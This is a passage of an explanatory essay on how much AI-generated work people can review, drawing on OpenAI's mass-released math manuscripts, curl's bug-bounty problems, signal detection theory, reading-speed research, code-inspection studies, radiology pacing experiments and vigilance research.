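# How much AI-generated work can people review? The evidence from cognitive load, decision fatigue and attention limits

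## What does it mean to say that human review is limited?

In human review, a person examines finished or proposed work and then accepts it, rejects it or has it changed. Editors review manuscripts, engineers review each other's code, and auditors review accounts. AI systems now produce a good deal of the material that reaches these reviewers, faster than anyone can read it. Many writers infer that the human mind limits how much people can review, and that money and ingenuity will not raise that limit very far.

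A recent case from mathematics shows why the inference is tempting. On October 6, 2026, the AI company OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, mostly produced by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had broken an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted another 14 that had needed repairs by October 10, which they consider normal at the frontier of the subject. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium chatbot service. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, experts usually need months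 or years to accept a major result.

About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. People have to check the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The papers are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague tried to read the paper solving one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. The mathematician Terence Tao has warned that mathematicians could go from having too few proofs to having more than they can handle, as The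 Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported.

Programmers met the problem earlier. In January 2024 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the data-transfer tool curl, complained that a person has to spend time on every security report and that respectable-looking reports take longer to dismiss. ITPro repeated his complaint in *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, its article on the end of the scheme that paid outsiders for such reports. LWN reported that he closed the scheme in January 2026 because the volume of AI-written rubbish had grown too great. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) includes a post called "AI Wrote the Code. Now Nobody Can Review It" among its sources for a study of what software practitioners write about review.

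### The argument in premises

Put formally, the argument runs like this:

1. At a given miss rate (the share of real errors that a reviewer fails to notice), a person can check only so much work in an hour.
2. Nobody holds AI output to that pace.
3. More reviewers, better tools and more practice cannot make up the difference.
4. So either coverage (the share of output that receives a given kind of review) must fall, or the quality of review must.

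It is hard to dispute that each person can review only so much. But organisations can choose whether to let output exceed that limit, and sometimes they hold it back. On October 26 OpenAI announced that its model had settled part of the Yang–Mills problem, a question in mathematical physics with a million-dollar prize. It then withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Stenberg also reduced the inflow of reports when he stopped paying for them. Holding work back has drawbacks (mathematicians complained about the secrecy), but it is an option missing from the conclusion's list.

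The argument that human review is limited depends mostly on the claim that people, tools and practice together cannot close the gap between how much work AI produces and how much people can review. Evidence that reviewers tire, or miss more when they hurry, does not establish this claim, because it shows only that one person working in one way has a limit. Whether a hundred people, or ten people with better tools, have the same limit needs separate evidence.

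### Why a review rate means nothing without a miss rate

Review capacity depends on how many of the faults people notice and how often they object to something that was fine. The amount of work they can look at is a poor measure, because anyone can scroll through 10,000 lines of code in an hour.

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting a blip on a radar screen, supplies the vocabulary. When a reviewer faces faulty work and objects, that is a hit; when the reviewer lets it through, a miss. An objection to sound work is a false alarm, and the acceptance of sound work is a correct rejection (the reviewer has correctly rejected the idea that something is wrong). The theory then separates two things that a raw miss rate runs together. Sensitivity is the ability to tell good work from bad. The criterion is the amount of suspicion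 a reviewer needs before objecting. In the simplest version, with H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and z for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher c means a reviewer is more reluctant to object. As an invented example, suppose three reviewers each examine 1,000 changes to a program, 100 of which are faulty.

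| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faults missed | Sound changes stopped | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 84% | 16% | 16 | 144 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 50% | 2.3% | 50 | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| Cal | 69% | 31% | 31 | 279 | 1 | 0 |

Ben misses three times as many faults as Ann but is equally good at telling faulty changes from sound ones. He is reluctant to object, perhaps because his manager counts delays. His manager might fix this by talking to him. Cal misses fewer faults than Ben but is a worse reviewer because he rejects sound changes almost at random. He needs more time, clearer material or better knowledge of the program. A firm that looked only at miss rates would train Ben instead of Cal.

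"Ten times faster at an unchanged miss rate" must also mean an unchanged false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything never misses a fault. False alarms take time too, since somebody has to look again at each correct change that was flagged.

The hit rate is usually unknown outside the laboratory. OpenAI withdrew or repaired 17 mathematical papers in the first days after somebody found errors in them, but nobody knows what fraction of the collection's errors had been found. An organisation's logs also leave the miss rate unknown, because they record only how much people reviewed and how often they objected. To measure the miss rate, someone has to plant known errors or wait for failures to surface.

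AI-written work may be harder to judge than human work at the same speed. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) observes that programmers who don't understand a system generally can't change it, so failure stops them. Reviewers of an AI-written change that has already passed its automatic tests have no such check, and can approve it while sincerely but wrongly believing they understand it. People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In a study Spinellis cites, students overrated how well they could explain devices such as a sewing machine or a can opener. Language models also write faulty code that looks right, and people tend to trust automated systems more than they should (automation bias).

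In the terms above, plausible-looking faults would lower sensitivity, while misplaced trust would mostly raise the criterion. However, Spinellis reasons from general psychology and does not compare reviewers of AI-written code with reviewers of human code. He extends the point from can openers to software as a conjecture, saying only that it "could well apply".

### Three separate claims about the mind

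Cognitive load, attention limits and decision fatigue involve different causes and lead to different predictions about when a reviewer will fail, but people tend to mix them up when they discuss the mental limits on review.

Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory, the small store of information a person can hold and manipulate at one time. John Sweller, an educational psychologist, built a theory around it in the 1980s. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself and depends on how many related elements a person must keep in mind at once, given what they already know. Extraneous load comes from the presentation. A thirty-line change to the way five parts of a program share one piece of data has a high intrinsic load however neatly the author lays it out. If the change is scattered over a dozen files with uninformative names, the extraneous load rises too. On this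 account, reviewers should miss more problems in more complex items, at any time of day. Clearer presentation should help, and experts should manage more than novices because they can hold a familiar pattern as a single element. Sweller developed the theory for teaching, so applying it to people who check finished work requires separate evidence.

Claims about attention concern what a reviewer notices. People take in only part of what is in view, and they tend to get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they monitor for them (the vigilance decrement). They also miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare (the low-prevalence effect). A reviewer limited in this way would overlook even simple faults late in a long session, and would overlook a larger share of them if the AI system improved and faults became scarce. Breaks might help with this kind of limit,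 but they wouldn't help a reviewer understand a change that was too complicated to grasp.

Decision fatigue is the claim that people make worse decisions after making many of them. The relevant measure is the number of decisions, regardless of how long or difficult each one is. The claim predicts that a tired reviewer will drift towards the easiest answer, which in most offices is approval. The reviewer's criterion (the threshold for approving work) would then shift even if their sensitivity (the ability to tell good work from bad) stayed the same. Psychologists dispute this claim more than the other two.

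Suppose two engineers each review code for two hours. One reviews four large, intricate changes and the other reviews sixty trivial ones, with faults equally common in both sets. If cognitive load is the main constraint, the first engineer should miss more faults. If it is decision fatigue, the second should grow steadily more lenient. If it is sustained attention, both should get worse over the session. Reporting only that "reviewers were overloaded" doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't help decide whether to shorten the session, simplify the changes or cut the number of decisions.

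### The arithmetic of capacity

For an organisation, the ceiling is a product:

capacity = reviewers × hours each × review rate

Take ten people who each review for two hours a day at 200 lines of code an hour. They can examine 4,000 lines a day. If AI systems write 40,000 lines a day, coverage is 10%. (These are round numbers for the sake of the sum; real review rates vary with the material and with the miss rate that people will put up with.)

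Reviewers also miss some of the faults in what they read. If the ten reviewers read a tenth of the output and miss 20% of the faults in it, and faults are spread evenly, they catch 80% of the faults in that tenth, or 8% of all faults. If their manager then tells them to read everything, they have to read 2,000 lines an hour. If their miss rate rises to 92% at that speed, they still catch 8% of all faults, so raising coverage from 10% to 100% has not made the product safer.

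To cover everything properly, the team needs a tenfold gain, which could mean three things. The first is per-item speed, where each reviewer reads 2,000 lines an hour and misses no more than before. The second is the amount of work reviewers can vouch for per hour. They may read no faster, but sampling or an automatic check lets each hour of reading support a judgement about ten times as much work. The third is total capacity, which the organisation could increase by hiring ninety more people without anyone reading faster. A tenfold gain in per-item speed would also deliver the other two if staff and hours stayed the same. But either of the other two can be achieved without faster reading, so even a firm limit on reading speed doesn't rule them out.

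One of the OpenAI manuscripts shows how someone can vouch for a theorem without reading its proof. The manuscript takes 199 pages to prove a result about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. Its Lean version states the theorem in nine lines, and Leech and colleagues see little room in them for trickery. A mathematician who trusts Lean can check the statement, leave the steps to the computer, and vouch for the theorem in a small fraction of the time it would take to read the paper.

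The mathematician has vouched only for the theorem, though, not the paper. Hindustan Times reported that a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen examined OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found that the Lean code did not match the written argument. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a genuine solution, but a reader would still have been wrong to rely on it to certify the text.

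### The economic version of the argument

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the most ambitious case that human review is limited. They argue that once AI agents can do most work cheaply, people's capacity to verify that work limits growth. A person may be able to judge one agent's output, they write, and still run out of hours when a hundred agents work at once. This limit comes from a shortage of time rather than of comprehension, so it could exist even if every claim about cognitive load, attention and fatigue were false.

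In the reduced form of their model, each task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate task *i* is i/K, where *i* is higher for harder tasks and K stands for computing power and accumulated knowledge. The cost to verify it is w·t/S, where w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the truth about an outcome emerges (milliseconds for a compiler error, years for a venture investment), and S is the stock of human experience. Firms automate a task when i/K is below the wage, and they can afford to verify it when w·t/S is below some budget B. As K grows, the share of tasks worth automating rises towards 100%, but the share that people can afford to verify still depends only on w, t, S and B. The tasks in between are cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

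That result is sound, but it follows directly from the set-up, because K appears in one cost and not the other. "Verification" is also broader than review here. It includes the whole period during which someone remains liable for an undiscovered error, so a high verification cost doesn't necessarily mean many hours of reading.

Two further claims make the outlook worse. The first is that AI adoption reduces the supply of future verifiers, which Catalini and his co-authors call the missing junior loop. Experience (S) builds up through routine work and deliberate practice and decays at a rate d, so in the long run S = (routine work + practice)/d. If AI takes over half of the routine work and no practice replaces it, S halves and the cost of verifying every task doubles. As evidence, Catalini and his co-authors cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative fall in employment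 among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This finding is relevant, but it measures employment and does not show that today's juniors will be worse at catching errors in ten years, or by how much.

The other claim is that firms will use AI to check AI because it is cheap, and that this will give them false confidence. If the system that does the work and the system that checks it tend to miss the same errors, the checker will pass the errors that matter. The model represents this with a "correlation penalty", which multiplies the speed at which AI behaviour drifts from what people intended. The mechanism is plausible, but in the core model it is only an assumption that the penalty is much greater than one, and all the alarming results about AI-led checking depend on it. To estimate the penalty, someone would have to give both systems the same faulty work and count the faults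 that both missed.

The model also does not support the claim that the gap cannot close. In the model, simulated practice narrows the gap by raising S, better monitoring tools by shortening t, and liability rules by pushing firms to raise B. How much each would achieve depends on quantities the model gives no values for, including how much work an experienced person can check in an hour and how many errors that person misses.

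## How fast can a person check material before errors slip through?

Reading speed limits how fast a reviewer can check material that must be read in full. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists said that adults normally read about 300 words a minute. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, traced that number to a few influential studies, including some with very easy texts and one with ten undergraduates from MIT. He then pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that people silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, and fiction, which has shorter words, at 260. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute. The participants were mostly university students, so the general public may be a little slower. Henry, Van Dyke and Kuperman, whose data he includes, found an average of 248 for students and 218 for people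 from the wider community.

A 2016 review by Rayner and four colleagues, summarised by Brysbaert, explains why nobody reads more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. The eyes take in text only when they stop, for 200 to 250 milliseconds at a time, and a reader sees about seven or eight letters clearly at each stop. Four stops a second at seven letters each comes to roughly 280 words a minute. Someone who moves through a page much faster, at the speeds promised by sellers of speed-reading courses, leaves parts of it unseen.

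Software can remove the eye movements by flashing one word after another at the same spot. Even then, Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?* puts the fastest rate confirmed with comprehension at no more than 800 words a minute. Ten times the ordinary rate would be 2,380. People can read somewhat faster than they normally do. In the 1970s, McConkie and Rayner got participants to speed up by rewarding them, without much loss of comprehension. But a tenfold gain in per-item speed looks impossible for prose that a reviewer must read in full.

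### Four items and ten bits a second

Working memory is another limit. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that adults can hold about four items in mind when they can't rehearse or group them. An item might be a single digit or a whole familiar phrase.

An engineer checking a change to a program might have to keep track of five things: a variable's old value, its new value, what another part of the program expects, what happens if the network fails, and a second process that writes to the same place. She'll probably lose track of one and have to look back, or write it down. That slows her down, but we can't use it to calculate how many lines she can check per hour, because the screen and her notes hold whatever she can't keep in mind.

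A more recent estimate does come with a rate attached. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Their method is to take a task, work out how many different actions a person could have taken that would matter to it, and ask how far the person's actual behaviour narrowed the range. In symbols:

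I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the uncertainty about what the person will do next, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the task and everything the person has done so far. If the person makes no mistakes, H(A|C) is zero.

An expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute types two words, or ten characters, a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister make the same calculation for people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record holder inspected it for 5.5 seconds, which gives 65/5.5, or 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached 17.7 bits a second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes reached 4.9.

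The estimates in "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" vary a good deal, with speech at 39 bits a second and reading at 28 to 45. This variation hardly matters for the paper's purpose, which is to explain why behaviour is about 100 million times slower than the flow of data from the eyes, but it would matter to anyone scheduling reviewers. The reading estimate also looks high. It is based on seven to nine letters per stop of the eyes, whereas Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute gives about 20 bits a second when calculated the same way as the paper's typing estimate.

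Zheng and Meister answer several objections to their estimate. To the objection that people with photographic memories must take in much more, they reply that such people would win memory contests, and the actual champions perform at the rates above. They argue that the impression of seeing a whole scene in detail at a single glance is largely an illusion, because people see sharply only near the centre of their gaze and can look wherever they want detail. They also consider whether the brain stores a great deal unconsciously. Kittens raised among vertical stripes do develop altered visual circuits, but Zheng and Meister calculate that the kittens learned about two bits from the experience. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of the body. This is a fair objection to a claim about all human behaviour,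 but it matters little for someone reading a report at a desk.

The estimate is a problem for review because it counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain–computer interfaces, calls this rate "task-relevant information flow". In typing, for example, it includes which key a person presses but not how hard they press it. The outcome of a review is often just approval or rejection, which is one bit at most, whether the reviewer took a minute or a week.

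Counting the bits in the material doesn't work either. Suppose a 1,000-line change has 40 characters a line and each character carries one bit, as in English, for a total of 40,000 bits. A reviewer would finish in 67 minutes at 10 bits a second, or in 15 to 24 minutes at Zheng and Meister's reading rates. But the usual professional advice implies five hours for a change of that size. Reviewers spend most of their time working out whether the code is right, and neither way of counting includes that work.

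### Why checking takes longer than reading

Brysbaert left proofreading out of his average reading speed because it is a different task from reading for understanding, but he describes older tests that come closer to checking. Participants read short paragraphs and marked a word towards the end of each that spoiled the sense. Undergraduates read about 309 words a minute on the Chapman–Cook test, which used primary-school-level text, and 212 on the Michigan test, which used college-level text. On the Minnesota test, students averaged 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978.

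People doing nominally the same task worked less than half as fast on the hardest version of the test as on the easiest. The versions also differed in length and layout, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. The psychologist Miles Tinker, who preferred the easy version, objected to the harder ones because they forced people to trade speed against accuracy. That is a defect in a test of reading, but reviewers face the same trade-off.

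A misplaced word is much easier to find than most of the faults that reviewers worry about. Suppose a programmer submits code that automatically refunds an online shop's customers when their parcels go missing. Another programmer could read the code in a few minutes, but to review it, she first has to work out what her colleague intended, including in cases his description doesn't mention, such as gift cards or a parcel that turns up after the refund. Then she has to check the code against each case. She also has to think about what is missing. If nothing stops a customer from claiming twice, no line of code will draw her attention to that, so she'll notice only if she thinks to check.

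AI-written work may make each of these steps harder. She can ask her colleague what he meant by a change he wrote, but if a language model wrote it, the closest thing to a record of intent is the prompt, which she may never have seen. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, adds that people make mistakes in many ways (slips, overload, a misread specification) and that a reviewer can often catch them by thinking differently from the author. That helps less against a language model's plausible-looking faults. He also cites research in which people working with automated systems became less likely to notice problems the system had failed to handle. In software, he suggests, that might be a missing test or missing error handling.

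If Spinellis is right, reviewers need to read AI-written code more slowly to keep the same miss rate. They can't work out how much more slowly from the established review rates, because engineers measured those on human-written programs long before language models could write code. The opposite effect is also possible, because AI systems tend to write tidy, consistently formatted code, which should reduce the extraneous load on the reader.

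### How fast engineers review code

Software engineers began to measure checking systematically in the 1970s. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a formal procedure used at IBM, in which several people with set roles prepare separately, go through a design or program together, and record the errors they find by type. Fagan reported substantial net improvements in quality and productivity. He did not present the procedure's timings as universal, and IBM told each installation to adapt the time estimates to its own circumstances in its manual *Inspections in Application Development* (1977).

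In *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), engineers at Bell Labs used data from several hundred inspections and later testing to model how the effort spent on each thousand lines related to the inspection's effectiveness. They then used the model to recommend a pace. It makes sense to set the pace this way, by first deciding how many errors you can tolerate.

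Over time the industry settled on a rule of thumb of 200 lines an hour or fewer. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, tested it with records from a course called the Personal Software Process. Each student wrote up to ten programs and logged the time they spent on each stage and every defect they removed. The logs included defects that came to light after the review, in compilation and testing. Paulk could therefore estimate the hit rate of each review. (Defects that nobody ever found are missing from the logs, so the true hit rates were probably somewhat lower.)

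For programs written in C, reviews at the recommended pace removed 52% of the defects present, and faster reviews removed 42%. For C++ the figures were 53% and 44%. These differences are statistically significant, but the speed limit was a poor predictor of the result of any single review. Whether a student kept to it explained only 2 to 3% of the variation in defects removed, and adding the student's ability, the program's size and the time spent writing it raised that to only 8 to 10%. Many reviews caught either every defect or none, which can easily happen when a small program has only two or three.

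Paulk also looked for the speed at which reviews start to fail, and found "no clear-cut point". Each extra hour a student spent per thousand lines was associated with another 2 to 4 percentage points of defects removed. Errors slipped through at every pace, including below 200 lines an hour, and somewhat more slipped through at faster paces.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two data sets from the same course, with 371 and 246 programs. The pace of review still mattered after they allowed for the developer's ability and other parts of the process. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviews caught nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. Kemerer and Paulk call this rate effective, and it was more effective than faster review, but it still missed nearly half of the defects in code.

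The students were reviewing their own programs, so the result is hard to apply to reviews of other people's. Authors know what they meant to write, so they can skip the slow work of reconstructing it, but they may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. Paulk has a little evidence that this repetition is a serious problem. In an industrial pilot project with five programmers and fifteen modules, authors' reviews of their own designs removed between 0 and 21% of the defects on average, depending on the programmer. Team inspections of the designs removed between 60 and 86%. The project was tiny, and the team had more reviewers as well as people who hadn't written the design, so this only hints that knowing what you meant to write helps less than it seems.

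SmartBear, which sells code-review software, recommends a faster pace based on a study at Cisco, the network equipment maker. In its own account, published by CM Crossroads, the company says reviewers should look at about 200 lines at a time, never more than 400, and stay below 500 lines an hour. When Cisco reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, they logged a below-average number of defects per line in 87% of cases.

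SmartBear has a commercial interest in quick, lightweight review, but a bigger problem is that it measured defects logged per line of code. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so this measure can't show what share reviewers caught. An engineer who quickly reviews a simple, sound change will log few defects without having missed any. Reviewers in the study also seemed to log defects at a fairly steady rate per hour. If so, defects per line would fall smoothly as people sped up, and there is no reason to set the limit at 450 or 500 lines an hour rather than 300 or 700.

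How fast people can review code also depends on what they count as a defect. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. Three-quarters had no effect on the software's visible behavior, but fixing them made the code easier to understand or change. A firm that cares only about failures its customers would notice might be able to review faster than usually advised, or its reviewers might be worse at catching those failures than their totals suggest. Review rates based on counts of all defects can't show which is true.

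### Scans and slides

Radiology has an experiment in which researchers controlled the pace, which code review mostly lacks. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies* (2015), Sokolovskaya and colleagues first measured how long each of five radiologists normally took to report on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then read twelve scans at that speed and another twelve, of similar difficulty, at twice the speed. They made 6 major misses in 60 scans (10%) at normal speed and 16 in 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at the faster speed.

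The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were so few scans. A standard calculation on those totals puts the increase in the rate of major misses between about 3 and 30 percentage points, and it doesn't account for the 120 readings coming from only five people. Sokolovskaya called for a larger study across several hospitals, with a more typical mix of cases. If the measured rates are accurate, a radiologist working at double speed would read about 63% more scans per hour without a major miss than at normal speed, and about five times as many with one.

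Hurrying may also change what radiologists are willing to report. Edwards and colleagues asked fourteen radiologists to read ninety images in three batches, each at a different speed, and false positives fell under time pressure. This suggests that people in a hurry set a higher criterion for reporting anything, so they may also leave out some real abnormalities they would otherwise have mentioned. Nearly all the radiologists coped with half their usual time, but they said they couldn't have kept it up.

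Records from ordinary practice are less clear. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, a researcher named Lazic compared how long radiologists had spent on scans they misread and on control scans. The misread CT scans had taken an average of 25.8 minutes and the controls 25.0. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. The samples were small (27 CT exams and 30 X-rays). The comparison also can't rule out an effect of speed, because radiologists choose their own pace and presumably spend longer on difficult scans, where mistakes are more likely anyway. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reported that Muroff and Berlin reviewed the literature and found arguments on both sides, with many papers based on a few radiologists and a limited number of scans.

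Larger workloads seem to go with more errors, but the common method of comparing workloads on shifts with and without errors is weaker evidence than it looks. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* described a study in which radiologists had read an average of 46.6 exams on shifts with a diagnostic error and 34.1 on shifts without one. A radiologist who reads 60 scans has twice as many chances to make a mistake as one who reads 30, so shifts with errors would be busier on average even if every scan got equally careful attention. To show that volume harms accuracy, researchers need to compare error rates per scan at different volumes.

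Under US federal rules, a person screening cervical smears and similar samples for abnormal cells may examine no more than 100 slides by eye in 24 hours. They must spread a full load over at least eight hours, which comes to 4.8 minutes a slide. Congress ordered a limit in 1988, after newspapers reported on laboratories where overworked screeners had missed cancers. The limit of 100 seems to be based more on professional judgement than on measurements of how the number of misses changes with slides per day.

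The rules forbid laboratories from treating 100 slides as a target. A supervisor must set an individual limit for each screener, based partly on rechecking 10% of the slides the screener passed as normal, and reassess it at least every six months. Laboratories therefore have to collect some evidence of how often screeners miss problems as well as how fast they work, and few software teams do anything similar.

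Each of these rates describes particular people doing a particular task, with a level of error that someone either accepted or didn't measure.

| Pace | Task | Familiarity | Errors at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 238 words of non-fiction a minute | Following the text; on error-spotting tests with harder text, 130 to 212 | Mostly students reading in their first language | Not applicable, as nobody was looking for errors |
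| Up to 200 lines of code an hour | Finding any defect in a small course program | Authors reviewing their own work | Nearly half of known defects missed |
| A radiologist's normal pace for abdominal CT | Finding any important abnormality | Specialists looking at unfamiliar patients | Major misses in about 10% of scans |
| Up to 100 slides a day | Finding abnormal cells | Trained screeners with individual limits | Each laboratory has to check |

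The pace depends on the task, varying by a factor of more than two among the error-spotting tests alone. It also depends on the miss rate a manager chooses to accept. The effect of familiarity is harder to quantify. Paulk's students never reviewed a stranger's program, and a specialist with years of practice may need less time than a trainee for the same scan.

### A thousand lines and fifty pages

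Suppose an AI system produces a 1,000-line change containing 20 defects. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer needs five hours to check it, or two and a half days at the two hours a day assumed in the earlier example of a ten-person team. If she does as well as Paulk's students, she misses about 10 of the 20 defects.

If she reads at 500 lines an hour, she finishes in two hours. If she catches 42% of the defects, the average for all of Paulk's faster C reviews, she finds about 8 and misses 12, though the true rate at 500 lines an hour might well be lower. The drop in defects found seems small for the three hours saved, but whether it is worthwhile depends on what her employer does with code that nobody has reviewed.

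For example, a reviewer might have five hours to check 2,500 lines of AI-written code that contain 50 defects. If the firm will release all the code regardless, she should read fast, because covering every line catches 21 defects and leaves 29, whereas carefully reviewing the first 1,000 lines catches about 10 and leaves 40. If the firm releases only what she has read, the careful review releases 1,000 lines with about 10 defects, and the fast one releases 2,500 lines with 29. The fast review then delivers more code, but with about 12 defects per thousand lines instead of 10. A firm might accept that higher defect rate in a shopping-list app, but it shouldn't in pacemaker software.

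A 50-page report with 500 words a page has 25,000 words, which a manager reading at Brysbaert's average speed can finish in an hour and three-quarters. She'll know what the report claims, and she may notice if two of its claims contradict each other. But she won't know from reading alone whether the sources exist and support the claims, or whether the numbers are right.

Checking a report's claims can take much longer than reading it. Suppose a 50-page report has four claims per page that need checking, and a reviewer spends five minutes on each, finding the source, reading the relevant passage and comparing it with the report. Checking all 200 claims would take nearly 17 hours. Reading the report as well brings the total to more than 18 hours, over ten times as long as reading alone. The five minutes is a guess, and the total depends heavily on it. If the report gives exact page references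 and each claim takes one minute, the total falls to about five hours. If the reviewer has to redo an analysis for every claim, the work could take months.

If each claim takes five minutes to check, reading accounts for less than a tenth of the work. If the manager could read twice as fast with no loss of understanding, she would save 53 minutes out of more than 18 hours, or about 5%. Cutting the time for each claim from five minutes to four would save her more than three hours.

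## What happens to attention in long sessions and when errors are rare?

A reviewer who spends 17 hours checking 200 claims may give the last one less attention than the first. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have measured it since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force recruited Norman Mackworth to study its radar operators.

Mackworth built a large dial with a pointer that jumped forward about once a second. Occasionally, at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double jump, and the participant had to press a button. A session usually lasted two hours, but operators lost about 10 to 15% of their efficiency after half an hour, and the air force made their shifts much shorter.

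*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since Mackworth's first paper in 1948. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call during the session, or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in vigilance, but urging people to pay close attention had no effect.

### Why performance falls

Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) acknowledge in *Advances in vigilance research* that, after more than 75 years of research, psychologists still disagree about why attention declines during long monitoring tasks. One group of theories, which *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* calls resource depletion, holds that monitoring is hard work and uses up a limited mental supply. Underload theories instead hold that the task is so dull that the mind wanders. On an opportunity-cost account, people keep weighing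 the task against whatever else they could be thinking about, and their attention soon shifts elsewhere when little of interest happens.

Mackworth's telephone call is hard to explain with the depletion theory, since answering a phone isn't much of a rest. A defender could reply that the call rested whatever mental resource watching the clock was using up. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover all the findings, and expect several causes to operate at once, in proportions that depend on the task.

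Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that a falling detection rate may reflect a higher criterion (people need stronger evidence before reporting a signal) rather than lower sensitivity (they become worse at telling signals from non-signals). In 1963, two teams used signal detection theory to distinguish the two. Broadbent and Gregory found a higher criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found lower sensitivity.

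Parasuraman later sorted the published experiments by type of task. Sensitivity fell only when events came quickly, roughly every 2.5 seconds or faster, and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. But in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in a much wider range of tasks. The average loss was 0.71 in standardised units, which psychologists would call moderate to large.

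Some of that loss may be an artefact of how d′ is calculated. Suppose an engineer reviews 100 sound changes and some faulty ones in each of two hours. She objects to 84% of the faulty changes in the first hour and 69% in the second, and never objects to a sound one. Because d′ can't be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, researchers commonly substitute half a false alarm, which here gives a rate of 0.5%. Her d′ seems to fall from 3.6 to 3.1. But if she had only become more reluctant to object, her true false-alarm rate might have fallen from 0.5% to 0.1%, leaving d′ at 3.6, and 100 sound changes an hour are too few to detect that fall.

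Thomson and colleagues tested this explanation by asking people to respond to words for four-legged creatures. For one group they mixed in words for other creatures, which produced more false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets with responses to these lures, the criterion still rose over the session but sensitivity no longer fell. Klein and Feltmate think it goes too far to conclude that sensitivity never falls. In their own experiment, it fell from 0.905 to 0.886 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although simulations show that this measure can drop when only the criterion has moved.

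Lapses in attention are also hard to distinguish from a higher criterion combined with lower sensitivity, because someone who stops looking for a minute makes no hits and no false alarms during that minute. When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that allows for lapses, they no longer found evidence of lost sensitivity and instead found evidence of lapses.

The criterion might also rise because people begin a session expecting more signals than there are, then report fewer until their reports roughly match the number that occur. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that strongly supported this explanation. If it holds for review, an engineer who expects many faults at the start of the day and has found two by noon will need stronger evidence to object to the next doubtful change.

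### Watching a clock and reading code

Most review differs from Mackworth's task because the material stays available until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts vigilance experiments, in which signals soon disappear, with medical image screening, in which experts can look at each image for as long as they choose. A code reviewer who daydreams for ten seconds can likewise go back and reread what she missed, but only if she notices that her attention lapsed.

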